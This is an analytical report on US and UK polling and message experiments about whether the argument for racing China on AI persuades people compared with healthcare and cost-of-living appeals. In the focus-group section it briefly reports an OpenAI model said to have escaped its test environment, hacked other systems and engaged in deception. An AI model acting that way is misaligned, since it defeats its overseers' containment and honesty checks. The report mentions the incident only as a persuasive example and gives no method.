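| Pew Research Center, October 2026 | Called the issue "very important" to their vote | 84% | 68% | 44% | Foreign policy 57% |
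| Rowland, October 2026 | Picked it among their top three | Inflation 46%, economy and jobs 31% | 28% | – | – |
| UA.News, October 2026 | Called it "extremely important" to their vote | 50% | 50% | – | Iran war 47% |

Economic concerns rank very high however the question is asked, and they cross party lines. In the Center Square poll, inflation came first among Democrats (47%), Republicans (45%) and independents (48%). Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that roughly three-quarters of adults were very concerned about the price of energy and about the price of food and consumer goods, and two-thirds about the cost of housing.

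Healthcare is harder to rank because 5% of people name it when they have to volunteer an answer, but more than two-thirds cite it when Pew asks about it directly. One reason may be that people count it as part of the cost of living. Drew Altman, the head of the health research organisation KFF, says in Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) that Americans think of healthcare costs as part of the household budget. When that poll asked which everyday expense Congress should tackle first, healthcare led with 31%, ahead of housing and food at 22% each. In Pew Research Center's *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (2026), 73% of adults called the affordability of healthcare a very big problem, compared with 66% for inflation.

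Healthcare also worries people who aren't currently paying much for it. GlobeSt's *Gallup Finds Financial Hardship Affecting Majority of US Households* (2026) reports that only 8% of Americans named healthcare among their family's most important financial problems, but about 60% feared they couldn't pay for treatment after a serious accident or illness.

Jobs rank lower as a public concern than the critics sometimes imply. In October, 48% of adults told Pew they were very concerned about people being unable to find work, up from 29% four years earlier. Slightly more, 50%, were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, even though hardly anyone names AI as the country's biggest problem.

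The second premise leaves out politics itself. The most common answer in Gallup's September survey was the government, at 26%. AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) describes an earlier Gallup survey in which about a third of Americans named politics and government as the top issue. About a third of young Americans named economics or affordability, compared with 13% of people aged 55 and over.

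Older people, who are the least likely to put affordability first, are also the most likely to say that America should lead in AI, as the critics would predict. But age groups differ in many other ways, including how they feel about China, so this is only weak evidence that worrying about money makes people care less about the AI race.

A foreign conflict can also rank high among public concerns. In Gallup's October survey, the war in Iran ranked almost level with the economy and healthcare. Americans are fighting in that war, and it may also have raised household costs. The share of Americans very concerned about energy prices rose from 43% in January, before the conflict, to 74% in October. Competition with China has had no such visible effect on petrol prices.

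None of these pollsters listed competition with China as a separate issue, and "foreign policy" is too broad to stand in for it. Pew Research Center found that 44% of voters considered AI very important to their vote, ranking it 11th of 16 issues, but those voters aren't necessarily thinking about China. The figure was 54% among voters backing Democratic candidates and 34% among those backing Republicans, but Republicans cared more about leading the world in AI when Pew asked about that in June.

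### Whether people judge policies by their biggest problems

Karlyn Bowman, a public opinion scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, defended the first premise to Rowland. She said everyone feels price rises, while people don't think about more abstract issues like the national debt in their daily lives. A seven-month lead over Chinese AI labs is at least as abstract as the debt.

The debt also shows that an issue can affect the country a great deal and still rank near the bottom with voters. In the 2026 fiscal year the federal government spent $1.052 trillion on net interest, more than the $965 billion it spent on defence, yet only 13% of voters put the debt and government spending in their top three. A defender of the race argument could fairly say that AI also matters a great deal despite its low ranking, but that would be a reason to pursue the policy and wouldn't make the argument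 more persuasive.

Whether people call something a big problem also depends on who is in power. In February 2025, just after Trump took office, 73% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats told Pew that inflation was a very big problem. By April 2026, 55% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats said so. Republicans and Democrats face the same prices in stores, so prices alone can't explain the reversal. Some people evidently decide how bad inflation is after deciding what they think of the government, which is the reverse of what the first premise describes.

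Party and opinions of the president also influence many people's votes. Pew Research Center's *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (2026) found that 63% of registered voters considered Trump a factor in their vote for Congress, including 44% who saw it as a vote against him. Republicans who trust Trump may accept the argument for racing China because he makes it, regardless of how the race would affect their rent.

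The first premise works better as a claim about attention. Carol, the retired school secretary, can sincerely say that America should lead in AI and still spend all the time she has for politics thinking about her insurance premium. On that reading, the critics' conclusion is right about what people prioritize and probably about how they vote, but not about whether they agree, since about three-quarters of Americans already think leading in AI matters at least somewhat.

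### Blue Rose Research and the objection to its questions

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats, has made the strongest attempt to connect AI with affordability. Its slide deck, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, is based on large online surveys from December 2025 to March 2026.

In December the firm asked 6,265 people which type of change they most wanted in America. Sixty-five percent chose changes to basic economic needs, such as healthcare funding and grocery prices, while 27% chose changes to "the kind of country America is". Trump voters were more likely to choose the economic option (71%) than Harris voters (59%).

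The second option combined three different goals: limiting the government's use of force, protecting rights and freedoms, and improving America's position on the global stage. Someone who wanted America to beat China but thought the police needed more power would have had trouble choosing it. The 27% therefore isn't a reliable measure of support for global leadership. It may be too high, because some people chose the option to protect civil liberties, or too low, because the other goals put some people off.

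A question put to 6,594 people in March came closer to testing the race argument. It offered two priorities for the government in managing the growth of AI. One was to help American workers who lose their jobs to AI, by funding new jobs and benefits like healthcare, even if that limited what technology companies could earn. The other was to give those companies incentives to keep innovating so that "America outcompetes the rest of the world", even if they profited while eliminating American jobs. Respondents preferred helping workers by 58% to 20%, and Trump voters did so by 50% to 24%.

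Blue Rose also asked in March whether people trusted two claims by government and technology industry leaders. Thirty-six percent trusted the claim that AI will create economic productivity that benefits everyone, and 56% distrusted it. Twenty-six percent trusted the claim that AI won't cause widespread job losses, and 67% distrusted it.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours rapid innovation, attacked the deck in *Polling as Propaganda* as a Democratic messaging document. It pointed to the last slide, which shows how much different videos raise support for Democrats. ITIF also finds no credible basis for the claim, in one of the deck's advertisements, that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. Its most important objection is that the March question makes people choose between workers and technology companies as though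 one could gain only at the other's expense.

That objection is correct. The question is also lopsided in a way that ITIF doesn't mention. The downside of helping workers falls on technology companies, while the downside of outcompeting the world falls on American workers, and most people would rather burden a technology company. It would be fairer to say that helping workers might slow American innovation, or to leave out the downsides of both options.

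ITIF is less convincing when it says that Blue Rose primed respondents with talk of a "rigged" economy. Much of that language is the firm's commentary on its slides. The question itself offered a choice between an America rigged for the elite and one that is "mostly fair for everyone", and 26% chose "mostly fair". And Blue Rose asked it in December, so it can't have influenced people who took a different survey in March.

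Another result suggests that some of Blue Rose's figures for concern about AI are too high. Fifty-six percent said they were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about losing a job in the next year for any reason. The first figure shouldn't be higher, since the second covers job losses of every kind, including those caused by AI. Mentioning AI apparently led some people to report a worry they wouldn't otherwise have reported.

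The direction of the 58% to 20% result is probably right, because polls that asked other questions have found something similar. In May 2026 Fox News asked voters whether protecting the public or promoting innovation was more important in AI policy, and 80% chose protecting the public, including 77% of Republicans. The size of Blue Rose's margin means little because the firm asked a loaded question. The result on shared prosperity is more reliable because people were only asked whether they trusted the claim. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) also reports that in a separate poll by The Economist and YouGov, 64% doubted AI's economic gains would benefit everyone.

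The evidence is weaker for Blue Rose's own conclusion that voters experience AI and the cost of living as "one unified threat". None of the questions in the deck tests this, and AI came 29th out of 39 in the firm's ranking of issues. If people saw AI and grocery prices as the same problem, AI should rank much higher. The connection may be forming, since AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year, but an issue that starts near the bottom also has plenty of room to rise.

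### China among the aims of AI policy

Comparing AI with healthcare is a slightly unfair test of the race argument, since a policy can make sense without being anyone's main concern. A more favourable test is to ask people already thinking about AI what the government should try to achieve with it.

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, Labow reports. According to the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy as highly important. About half gave promoting innovation that rating, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China.

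Competition with China came last in AP-NORC's poll, around 30 points behind the two leading aims. The poll is better evidence for the critics than Blue Rose's question because respondents rated each aim separately and weren't told who would pay for it.

A politician who talks about AI mainly as a contest with China is emphasizing the aim on the list that the fewest people rate highly. It is also one of the more partisan aims. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to growth and to competing with countries like China, while both parties gave similar weight to human control, workers and innovation. The result doesn't mean people would give up the lead for the sake of workers. They may want both, and those who called competition somewhat important may still care about it.

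Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota who took part in the poll, said his main worry about AI was losing his job. He imagined a line of self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. Telling him that the trucks would be American rather than Chinese would probably not ease that worry.

The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and other creative workers, published a sponsored poll in March with a similar result. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that more people supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The campaign called this "a vote-moving issue".

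Its members have a direct interest in the answer, because AI companies train models on their work. Popularity also isn't evidence that an issue affects how people vote. Almost anyone will agree that artists should be paid, but very few people choose a senator for that reason. The result about guardrails is believable because AP-NORC, which has no such interest, also found that safety-related aims ranked above competition with China.

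### Whether winning would lower prices or improve healthcare

The third premise is wrong if it means that nobody offers the public anything, since the Action Plan itself promises medicines and affordable power. West's *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2026) comes from a June 2026 Senate banking committee hearing on "Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance". Some lawmakers evidently recognize that it is hard to persuade the public with dominance alone.

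Advocates also have an economic argument. ITIF asks how anyone could solve the affordability problem without higher productivity, which eliminates some jobs and lowers prices. Suppose an insurer employs ten clerks at $1,000 a week each to process 1,000 claims, so that each claim costs $10. With AI, five clerks and $1,000 of software can do the same work for $6 a claim. If insurers have to compete for customers, premiums fall. If the same happens across shops, hospitals and warehouses, most people can afford more.

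But the $4 saving reaches customers only if competition forces the insurer to pass it on. Otherwise it becomes profit. The five clerks also need new jobs, and protecting workers is one of the two aims that AP-NORC's respondents rated highest. People who distrust the claim that AI's gains will benefit everyone understand the argument but doubt that they would get their share.

The public doesn't expect AI to do much for household finances. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% expected AI to help medical research, but only 19% expected it to help the economy, 14% to help with household utility costs, and 5% to help relations between the United States and China. A YouGov poll from around the end of May found that more people expected AI to hurt the economy than to help it. In 2026, 79% of Americans told Gallup they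 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, up from 73% the year before.

Medicine is clearly the best promise advocates have, since most people already believe it. But 73% of adults told Pew that the affordability of healthcare is a very big problem, and new treatments don't quite address that, since even an excellent cancer drug can be expensive. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Americans divided over AI's effect on healthcare, so faith in AI for medical research doesn't seem to extend to its use in clinics or insurance offices.

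Some critics go further and say that AI is already making basics more expensive. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, points to health insurers that use AI to decide whether to approve treatment, and to property insurers that use it to assess climate risks. It quotes the consulting firm McKinsey as crediting AI with a 10 to 15 percent increase in "premium growth". But an insurer's premium income can grow because it sells more policies, so the figure doesn't show that any customer is paying more. The concern that data centres raise electricity bills is a more concrete version of the same complaint.

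A bigger difficulty for advocates is that even if AI does cut prices and cure diseases, these benefits come mainly from using it. A hospital in Ohio could use a good model to read scans more accurately whether American labs were seven months ahead of China or two. The promise of cheaper goods and better treatment is a reason to build and adopt AI, but to make it a reason to race, advocates have to show that Americans would get less of both if China led.

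They can reasonably start by pointing out that the leading companies employ people and pay taxes at home, and that a country that depends on a rival for its best models could lose access to them. But these claims are more complicated than the promise of a cure and less directly tied to the family budget. Kelly's parent would have to believe that AI will lower costs, that the savings will reach ordinary families, and that this depends on staying ahead of China. The parent would also still have to pay for soccer until any savings arrived.

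The third premise is therefore false as critics usually state it, but a weaker version is true. Advocates do offer something on prices and healthcare, but it is mostly in the future, most people don't expect it to help the economy, and much of it doesn't depend on which country wins.

### Low attention to AI and the case for safety

Groups that campaign for safer AI might welcome China's low ranking, but AI also ranks low, which is a problem for them. Eight in ten Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, but only one in a hundred named technology as the country's most important problem. People preoccupied with rent are as unlikely to focus on warnings about superintelligence as on warnings about China.

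People who do think about AI may also worry about a different danger. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* describes polling in which voters leaned towards economic disruption as a bigger worry than AI falling out of human control. AP-NORC found the two almost level, though it asked about government aims and let people rate both. Either way, a campaigner who talks only about losing control leaves out economic disruption, which people care about at least as much.

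In a poll for the Rainey Center, a policy research group, 81% of voters called it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection, according to Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*. This doesn't necessarily contradict the low ranking, because the question, like RAND's about leading the world in AI, did not ask voters to weigh AI against other issues. It also combined AI with jobs, which many voters already worry about.

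In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy, by far the highest share for any of the 12 issues listed. The share for healthcare was 28%. Many people may not know where the parties stand on AI, and so could still be open to arguments from either side.

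## Experiments on whether the argument changes minds

Someone undecided about AI might come to support building it fast after hearing about China, or after hearing about shorter hospital waits. Polls can't show which argument persuaded them, because polls record what people think at one moment, not why. To test this, researchers run message experiments, in which they randomly assign people to groups, show each group a different argument, and then ask everyone the same question. A control group sees no argument and serves as the baseline.

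Suppose chance decides which of 2,000 people watch a commercial about Chinese AI, so the 1,000 who watch it and the 1,000 who don't should otherwise be much alike. Afterwards, 600 viewers and 590 non-viewers say America should build more data centres. The commercial persuaded about ten people at most, and a difference that small could easily be luck. Without the non-viewers for comparison, the sponsor would probably have credited the commercial with persuading all 600.

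Asking viewers what they thought of the commercial doesn't solve the problem. Carol, the retired school secretary, would probably call it convincing because she already distrusts the Chinese government, but she would have given the same answer about data centres without seeing it. Many pollsters ask whether an argument makes people "more likely" to support something, and Carol may well say yes just to show that she agrees with the argument. A message can be popular because people already believe it, in which case it doesn't change their minds.

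### The 2018 experiment on an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested something close to the race argument in 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and published the results in 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes how they randomly assigned Americans to four groups and had three of the groups read a short news article.

One article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official. Another warned that an arms race with China could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. The control group read no article.

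Everyone then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so that it does not fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

The article about staying ahead of China had no clear effect on either answer. Only the warning that quoted Musk had a clear effect. It made people less willing to invest more in military AI, which is the opposite of what the race argument is meant to achieve. Zhang and Dafoe put the drop at 27%.

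They don't explain what the 27% is a percentage of. GovAI's published appendix covers how many people in each group gave no answer (between 12% and 14%) and how closely the two answers were related, but not the scale on which this effect was measured. The figure more likely means 0.27 of a point on a scale of agreement than 27 percentage points, because the appendix reports other answers as averages on such scales. A drop of 0.27 would occur if about one reader in four moved one step towards disagreeing, which is believable. A drop of 27 percentage points would be an extraordinary effect for one short article.

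Testing three articles on two statements also means six comparisons with the control group. If none of the articles had any effect, and each comparison independently had a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The version with Hawking contained much the same warning but had no clear effect, which is another reason for caution. Readers may have taken Musk more seriously on the subject, or the appeal to common humanity may have softened the warning.

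The experiment was a hard test for the article about staying ahead of China, because all the participants had already read much of its argument. Before the articles, everyone, including the control group, read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning and that both countries were spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. The statement about military AI then included the argument's main reason again, not falling behind China. Zhang and Dafoe therefore measured what an article adds to a warning about Chinese AI. The warning may have had a large effect by itself, which their experiment couldn't detect.

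Both statements were also about military AI and diplomacy. Someone might want the Pentagon to match China's drones and still want strict rules for chatbots, so the experiment can't show whether any of the articles changed people's minds about regulation, data centres or how fast companies should develop civilian AI.

On average, participants weakly agreed with both arming and cooperating. Their two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, so they didn't treat the two as opposites. Among those who read the warning with Musk's quotation, the correlation was −0.12, so they were a little more likely to see the two as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that anyone who wants to warn the public about an arms race has to explain what racing would put at risk.

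Many participants may also have doubted that America had a lead to protect. In a separate part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked some people to rate American AI research and others to rate China's. Forty-six percent called America's above average or the best in the world, and 52% said the same of China's.

### Five messages in Britain

The most useful recent experiment is in Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), for which the polling company Focaldata surveyed 2,004 adults in Britain in February. Teneo is a consultancy that sells communications advice, so it has a reason to find that the choice of message matters, but less reason to prefer one message to another.

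Teneo randomly divided the participants into six groups. The control group of 325 people saw no argument, while the other five groups, of about 336 people each, read one argument for AI of 126 to 144 words. Everyone then said whether they supported or opposed the increasing use of AI in the UK. The table leaves out the few who said they didn't know. The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals calculated from Teneo's counts.

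| Message | Supporters | Share | Difference from controls, in points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 146 of 323 | 45.2% | – | – |
| AI will make Britain a global success story | 161 of 337 | 47.8% | +2.6 | −5.0 to +10.2 |
| AI can make us all better off | 148 of 325 | 45.5% | +0.3 | −7.3 to +8.0 |
| AI will revolutionise our public services | 183 of 329 | 55.6% | +10.4 | +2.8 to +18.1 |
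| AI will transform everyday life | 166 of 319 | 52.0% | +6.8 | −0.9 to +14.6 |
| AI can be developed safely and responsibly | 150 of 331 | 45.3% | +0.1 | −7.5 to +7.7 |

With 336 people in a group and support near 50%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 336), or about 5.3 points either way. The margin for a difference between two groups is larger, about 7.6 points, because luck can affect both figures.

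The message about national success raised support by 2.6 points, well within that margin. The experiment was too small to tell whether the message won over one reader in ten, had no effect, or put some people off. With groups of this size, Teneo had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 11 points, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

The public-services message did have a clear effect. A difference this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for Teneo's testing of five messages. Support was also higher in every group of voters Teneo reports, including supporters of Labour, the Conservatives and Reform UK, though these subgroups were small.

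The message about public services did better than the one about national success by 7.8 points, with a margin of error of about 7.6. The true advantage could therefore be anything from almost nothing to 15 points, which makes this real but weak evidence. A repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller advantage, because the highest of five scores is usually partly due to luck.

Teneo's summary that "only one argument really changed minds" is too strong. The message about everyday life, which promised help with paperwork, energy bills and caring for older people, finished only 3.6 points behind the one about public services, a gap too small for the experiment to distinguish them.

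Readers who liked the public-services message talked mostly about the National Health Service (NHS) when Teneo asked what they liked about it. They mentioned shorter waits (27%), less paperwork for frontline staff (24%) and relief for an overstretched service (23%) more often than medical research (13%). The message also promised better cyber-defences and help in detecting "hostile state activity", but only 6% of these readers mentioned safety or security.

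The message about national success is a weak stand-in for the race argument because it doesn't name China. It says that Britain "can't afford to sit it out" and that British firms will hopefully "take on global rivals", which is closer to a promise of prosperity than a warning about a dangerous enemy. Britain also isn't competing for first place. An American who fears Chinese domination might respond to the race argument much more strongly than a Briton who wants the country to have more successful technology companies.

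The NHS result may not apply in the United States either. Taxes pay for most British healthcare, so patients can expect to benefit from a more efficient service without worrying about the bill. An American version of the message would have to include a promise of lower costs as well as shorter waits, which may be harder to believe.

Teneo's results also give some reason to doubt critics who think politicians only need to talk about household finances. The message that AI can make everyone better off, through higher productivity, higher wages and more secure jobs, had almost no measurable effect. Only 43% of its readers found it believable and 36% found it relevant to them, the lowest scores of the five messages. It didn't promise lower prices, so a message about the cost of groceries might have done better.

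By contrast, 63% of the people who read the message about safety found it believable and 60% found it relevant. These ratings were about as high as those for the public services message, or higher. Yet the readers' support for AI was the same as the control group's. If Teneo had only asked people which messages they found convincing, it would have recommended the safety message, which seems to have persuaded hardly anyone.

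People in the industry were no better at guessing. Teneo asked about 500 British technology professionals which of the five messages would most persuade the public. About a fifth chose public services, the share expected if they had picked at random.

A gain of ten points is a lot for a single short text. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), prepared for a climate coalition, reports the effects of American campaign messages about AI. The best of those shown raised support for the candidate by 1.9 percentage points, which put it in the 95th percentile. Smaller effects are natural there because people hold political loyalties more firmly than opinions on AI, but the comparison is still a reason not to expect ten points every time.

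That message was also partly about healthcare, but it promised to limit AI, saying that people, not machines, should make important decisions about healthcare, job applications and legal rights. Messages about fraud protection (1.7 points) and children's safety (1.3) were close behind. None of the messages shown mentioned China, and Blue Rose Research's larger set of video experiments measures support for Democrats rather than for AI.

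### How American voters rate the arguments

American pollsters have compared the race argument with economic ones, but mostly by asking people how persuasive they find each argument. In May 2026 the Rainey Center, a policy research group, read 1,010 registered voters eight arguments for building data centres and asked whether each made them more or less likely to support construction. *Data Centers* (2026) reports the share who said "more" minus the share who said "less". In July the group showed 1,017 voters pairs drawn from nine arguments and had them choose one from each pair (*Jobs Wins the Argument*, 2026).

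| Argument for data centres | Net rating, May | Share of pairings won, July |
|---|---|---|
| They bring their own power and recycle water | +37 | 57% |
| Their taxes lower local property taxes | +36 | – |
| They create blue-collar jobs that can't be outsourced | +35 | 65% |
| AI can keep prices low | +33 | 57% |
| AI will keep the economy growing | +31 | 60% |
| Without them, China will win the AI arms race | +30 | 40% |
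| They make everyday services, such as streaming, cheap | +26 | 34% |
| Without them, data will be stored in China | +24 | 39% |

In the May ratings, the arms-race argument was only five points behind the jobs argument and three behind the low-prices argument. When voters had to choose between arguments in July, the jobs argument won 65% of its pairings and the arms-race argument won 40%. In May, people could approve of every argument and approved of most of them, so voters' preference became clear only when they had to pick one.

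In the May poll, voters gave the arms-race argument a net rating of +30. But when the same voters ranked seven priorities for data centre policy, only 10% put beating China in the AI race first and 36% put it last, the worst result of the seven. Many of them evidently thought the argument was good even though they didn't much want what it was used to support.

The result goes slightly against what the Rainey Center might have hoped to find. The Center writes as a supporter of data centres, blames misinformation for much of the opposition, and recommends combining the China argument with economic ones. After an earlier poll, it wrote that support "crystallizes", especially among Republicans and independents, when people see data centres as part of the competition with China.

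In May, Republicans split evenly, 39% to 39%, between making it easier to build data centres at home and putting local concerns about electricity and water first, even if more data centres then went overseas. Independents preferred local concerns by 50% to 18%. The question mentioned China as a place where companies might build instead. That argument seems to have had some appeal for Republicans, but there was little sign that it persuaded independents.

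Neither of the Rainey Center's polls had a control group, so they can't show that the jobs argument persuades anyone or that the arms race argument doesn't. Some of the arguments also make stronger claims than others. The one about water and power opens with the claim that people have spread "a lot of lies" about data centres, and most people want to side with the truth. None of the eight arguments tested in May was about healthcare.

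Voters responded less favourably to economic and scientific promises in real quotations than the Rainey Center's results might suggest. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters statements by well-known people without naming the speakers. David Sacks's call to help American companies "win" by removing red tape and building the most AI infrastructure got 35% agreement and 21% disagreement. Sam Altman's claim that faster scientific progress will bring enormous gains in quality of life did only slightly better, with 38% agreeing and 18% disagreeing.

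The most popular statement, with 60%, was Pope Leo XIV's call for people who build AI to cultivate "moral discernment". It requires nothing of the public and hardly anyone could object to it, so its popularity doesn't show that it would change anyone's view of a data centre. The Sacks quotation also doesn't mention China, which may be the part of the argument that persuades people.

Other pollsters combine China with promises of jobs, which makes it impossible to tell how much the mention of China matters. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* compares two replies to the argument that more data centres would boost the economy, create good local jobs and keep America competitive with countries like China. A reply about protecting consumers from higher bills and environmental harm appealed to people more than one about simply slowing or stopping construction. Someone who accepts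 the original argument may care only about the jobs.

### What people say in focus groups

Focus groups are useful for hearing how people react to an argument in their own words. They can't measure how much the argument changes opinion, because they have few participants, who hear one another's answers, and usually no control group.

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In dial tests, participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) doesn't name a sponsor. It is mainly about how to win support for safety rules, and the firm tested an optimistic script as the opposing case.

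That script did badly. Participants didn't believe its claims that AI would bring exponential improvements in health and longevity, food production and the economy. They also doubted that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use or be an endlessly patient tutor for children. A better-written script might have done better, and people who had come to discuss the dangers of AI may have been in a sceptical mood.

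The two messages about health promised different things, which may explain the different reactions. Teneo's readers liked the idea of shorter waits, while the participants in America disbelieved a promise that sounded almost miraculous. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply*, medical research was the only one of 13 areas in which more people expected AI to help than to harm, by a margin of 41 points. Advocates may do better with a modest claim about scans or new drugs than with a promise that everyone will live much longer.

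China came up mainly among conservatives, who worried more than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get control of chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men raised the main objection to regulation, that it would restrict the United States but not China. But Engagious reports that most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so they shared the fear behind the race argument without seeing racing as the only response.

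Engagious also says that one change to its safety script had "a sizable persuasive effect". In July the script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals more than conservatives. In August it instead described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Many participants hadn't heard of the incident, and Engagious says they were horrified. The example may well be more persuasive than the warnings. But the firm had also rewritten other parts of the script, and several weeks had passed, so only an experiment could isolate the example's effect.

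Politicians who talk about security may also misjudge what people hear. National Security Action's *Voters Increasingly View Technology and Cybersecurity as Pressing National Security Issues* describes another set of focus groups, in ten states, in which the phrase "national security" reminded many voters of hacking, online scams and stolen data. A voter who hears that AI is a national security matter may think first of a parent who lost money to a fake phone call, and so want more regulation of AI. Yet the Rainey Center's argument about family photos and passwords stored in China, which makes the threat personal, did no better than its arms race argument.

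### When rivalry raises support

The best sign that fear of China can increase support for building AI fast is still the 14-point rise that America's New Majority Project found in a survey without a control group. In an experiment on the trade war with China, reading that trade makes conflict less likely reduced support for the trade war, except among participants with strong security concerns. The race argument may likewise affect people who already fear China differently from people who have barely thought about it, so a national average could hide a large effect on a minority.

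Experiments on domestic AI policy have so far left China out. Toscano and Stone work with the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has publicly opposed preemption of state AI laws. In their January survey of almost 6,200 Americans, they described a candidate for Congress with a randomly chosen party and position on AI. The candidate wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children, limit state regulation of AI, or speed up permits for power plants that supply data centres. Voters said whether this made them more or less likely to support the candidate.

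Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Faster permits and limits on state regulation, two policies that advocates often defend by citing China, did much worse. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral about them, and Republicans in the states that Toscano and Stone studied closely were more negative. Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, but the voters were still predicting their own behaviour. Nobody told them that the candidate wanted to limit state laws to beat China, and that reason might have made Republicans more enthusiastic.

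Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment in seven countries has the same gap, because it varied the policies and not the arguments for them.

The University of Virginia's National Security Institute, which believes that American security will depend on data centres, has done research closer to the subject. Since June 2026 it has collected more than 7,300 responses on why people oppose data centres. In one experiment it randomly assigned people to consider a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that people judged the other facilities on their own pros and cons, but judged data centres by what they thought of the AI industry as a whole.

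If so, cheaper electricity or a new park may not be enough to win over people who live near a data centre. An argument that improved people's opinion of AI in general could be more effective, and the race argument might do that. The institute also ran an experiment on which kinds of local investment people would prefer, but none of the studies it describes tests an appeal to competition with China.

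### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a recent American experiment with a control group that compares the race argument with messages about healthcare and the cost of living. Zhang and Dafoe tested a version of the race argument in 2018, but compared it with warnings of war. Teneo tested messages about healthcare and living standards, but in Britain and without mentioning China. The Rainey Center compared arguments about China with arguments about jobs and prices, but only asked American voters which they preferred.

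The missing experiment would need at least five groups. The control group would read something of the same length on an unrelated subject. Each of the other four would read a different message: that America must build AI fast to stay ahead of China, that AI will shorten waits for medical treatment and lower its cost, that AI will lower everyday prices, or the China and healthcare arguments together. The combination matters because politicians rarely use one argument at a time, and advocates need to know whether mentioning China makes the healthcare argument more persuasive.

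The messages should be equally specific and make equally modest claims. A vivid warning about Chinese surveillance would have an unfair advantage over a vague sentence about efficient hospitals, and a promise to cure cancer would have the same advantage over a dry paragraph on chip production. The messages should also come from the same speaker or be unattributed, so that opinions of the speaker don't distort the comparison.

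The questions asked afterwards should not mention China, so that the control group doesn't hear the race argument by accident. Separate questions should cover building faster, regulating less and restricting chip sales, because a message could easily raise support for chip controls without changing opinions on safety rules. Others should cover where AI ranks among other issues, whether people would accept a data centre nearby, and how they would vote. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

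The experiment would have to be much larger than Teneo's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups when opinion is near 50%, researchers need roughly 3.92 ÷ *d*² people in each group, where *d* is the difference as a proportion (0.05 for five points). Detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,570 people per group, or 7,850 across all five groups. Blue Rose Research surveyed almost that many in a single day in March. Detecting a two-point difference, which would be more typical of political messages, would take about 9,800 people per group, or 49,000 in all.

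## Explanations for why the argument may not persuade

Until someone runs that experiment, nobody can say for certain why the race argument hasn't persuaded more people. Most people choose caution over speed even when pollsters ask only about AI, so competing worries about rent, insurance and grocery prices can't be the whole reason. At least five other explanations fit some of the evidence, and several could be true at once.

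### Local costs and distant gains

People who live near a data centre get the noise, the power lines and perhaps a higher electricity bill. A lead over China would benefit the whole country later, if at all. Someone can accept that America gains and still think a data centre would be bad for their own town. If this is why the argument doesn't persuade people, those of every party would worry about costs they can see on a bill, and they would like data centres less when the site is nearby.

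In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people, 77% were worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares among Republicans, Democrats and independents (Reuters, 2026). Mark Thompkins, a Republican who lives outside Indianapolis, said, "My electric bills are high as it is." In the same poll, 33% agreed that building data centres rapidly was mainly a good thing, while 64% disagreed. When asked about a data centre in their own community, 14% were fine with it and 57% would oppose it.

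Supporters of different parties share the worry about bills, as the explanation predicts, but the results on location fit less well. Support falls from 33% for rapid building in general to 14% for a data centre nearby, yet slightly fewer people oppose the local data centre than the national build-out. If the main problem were having to live beside a data centre, more people should oppose the local one. The comparison is rough because only the national question was about pace. Still, many people seem to dislike the build-out wherever it happens.

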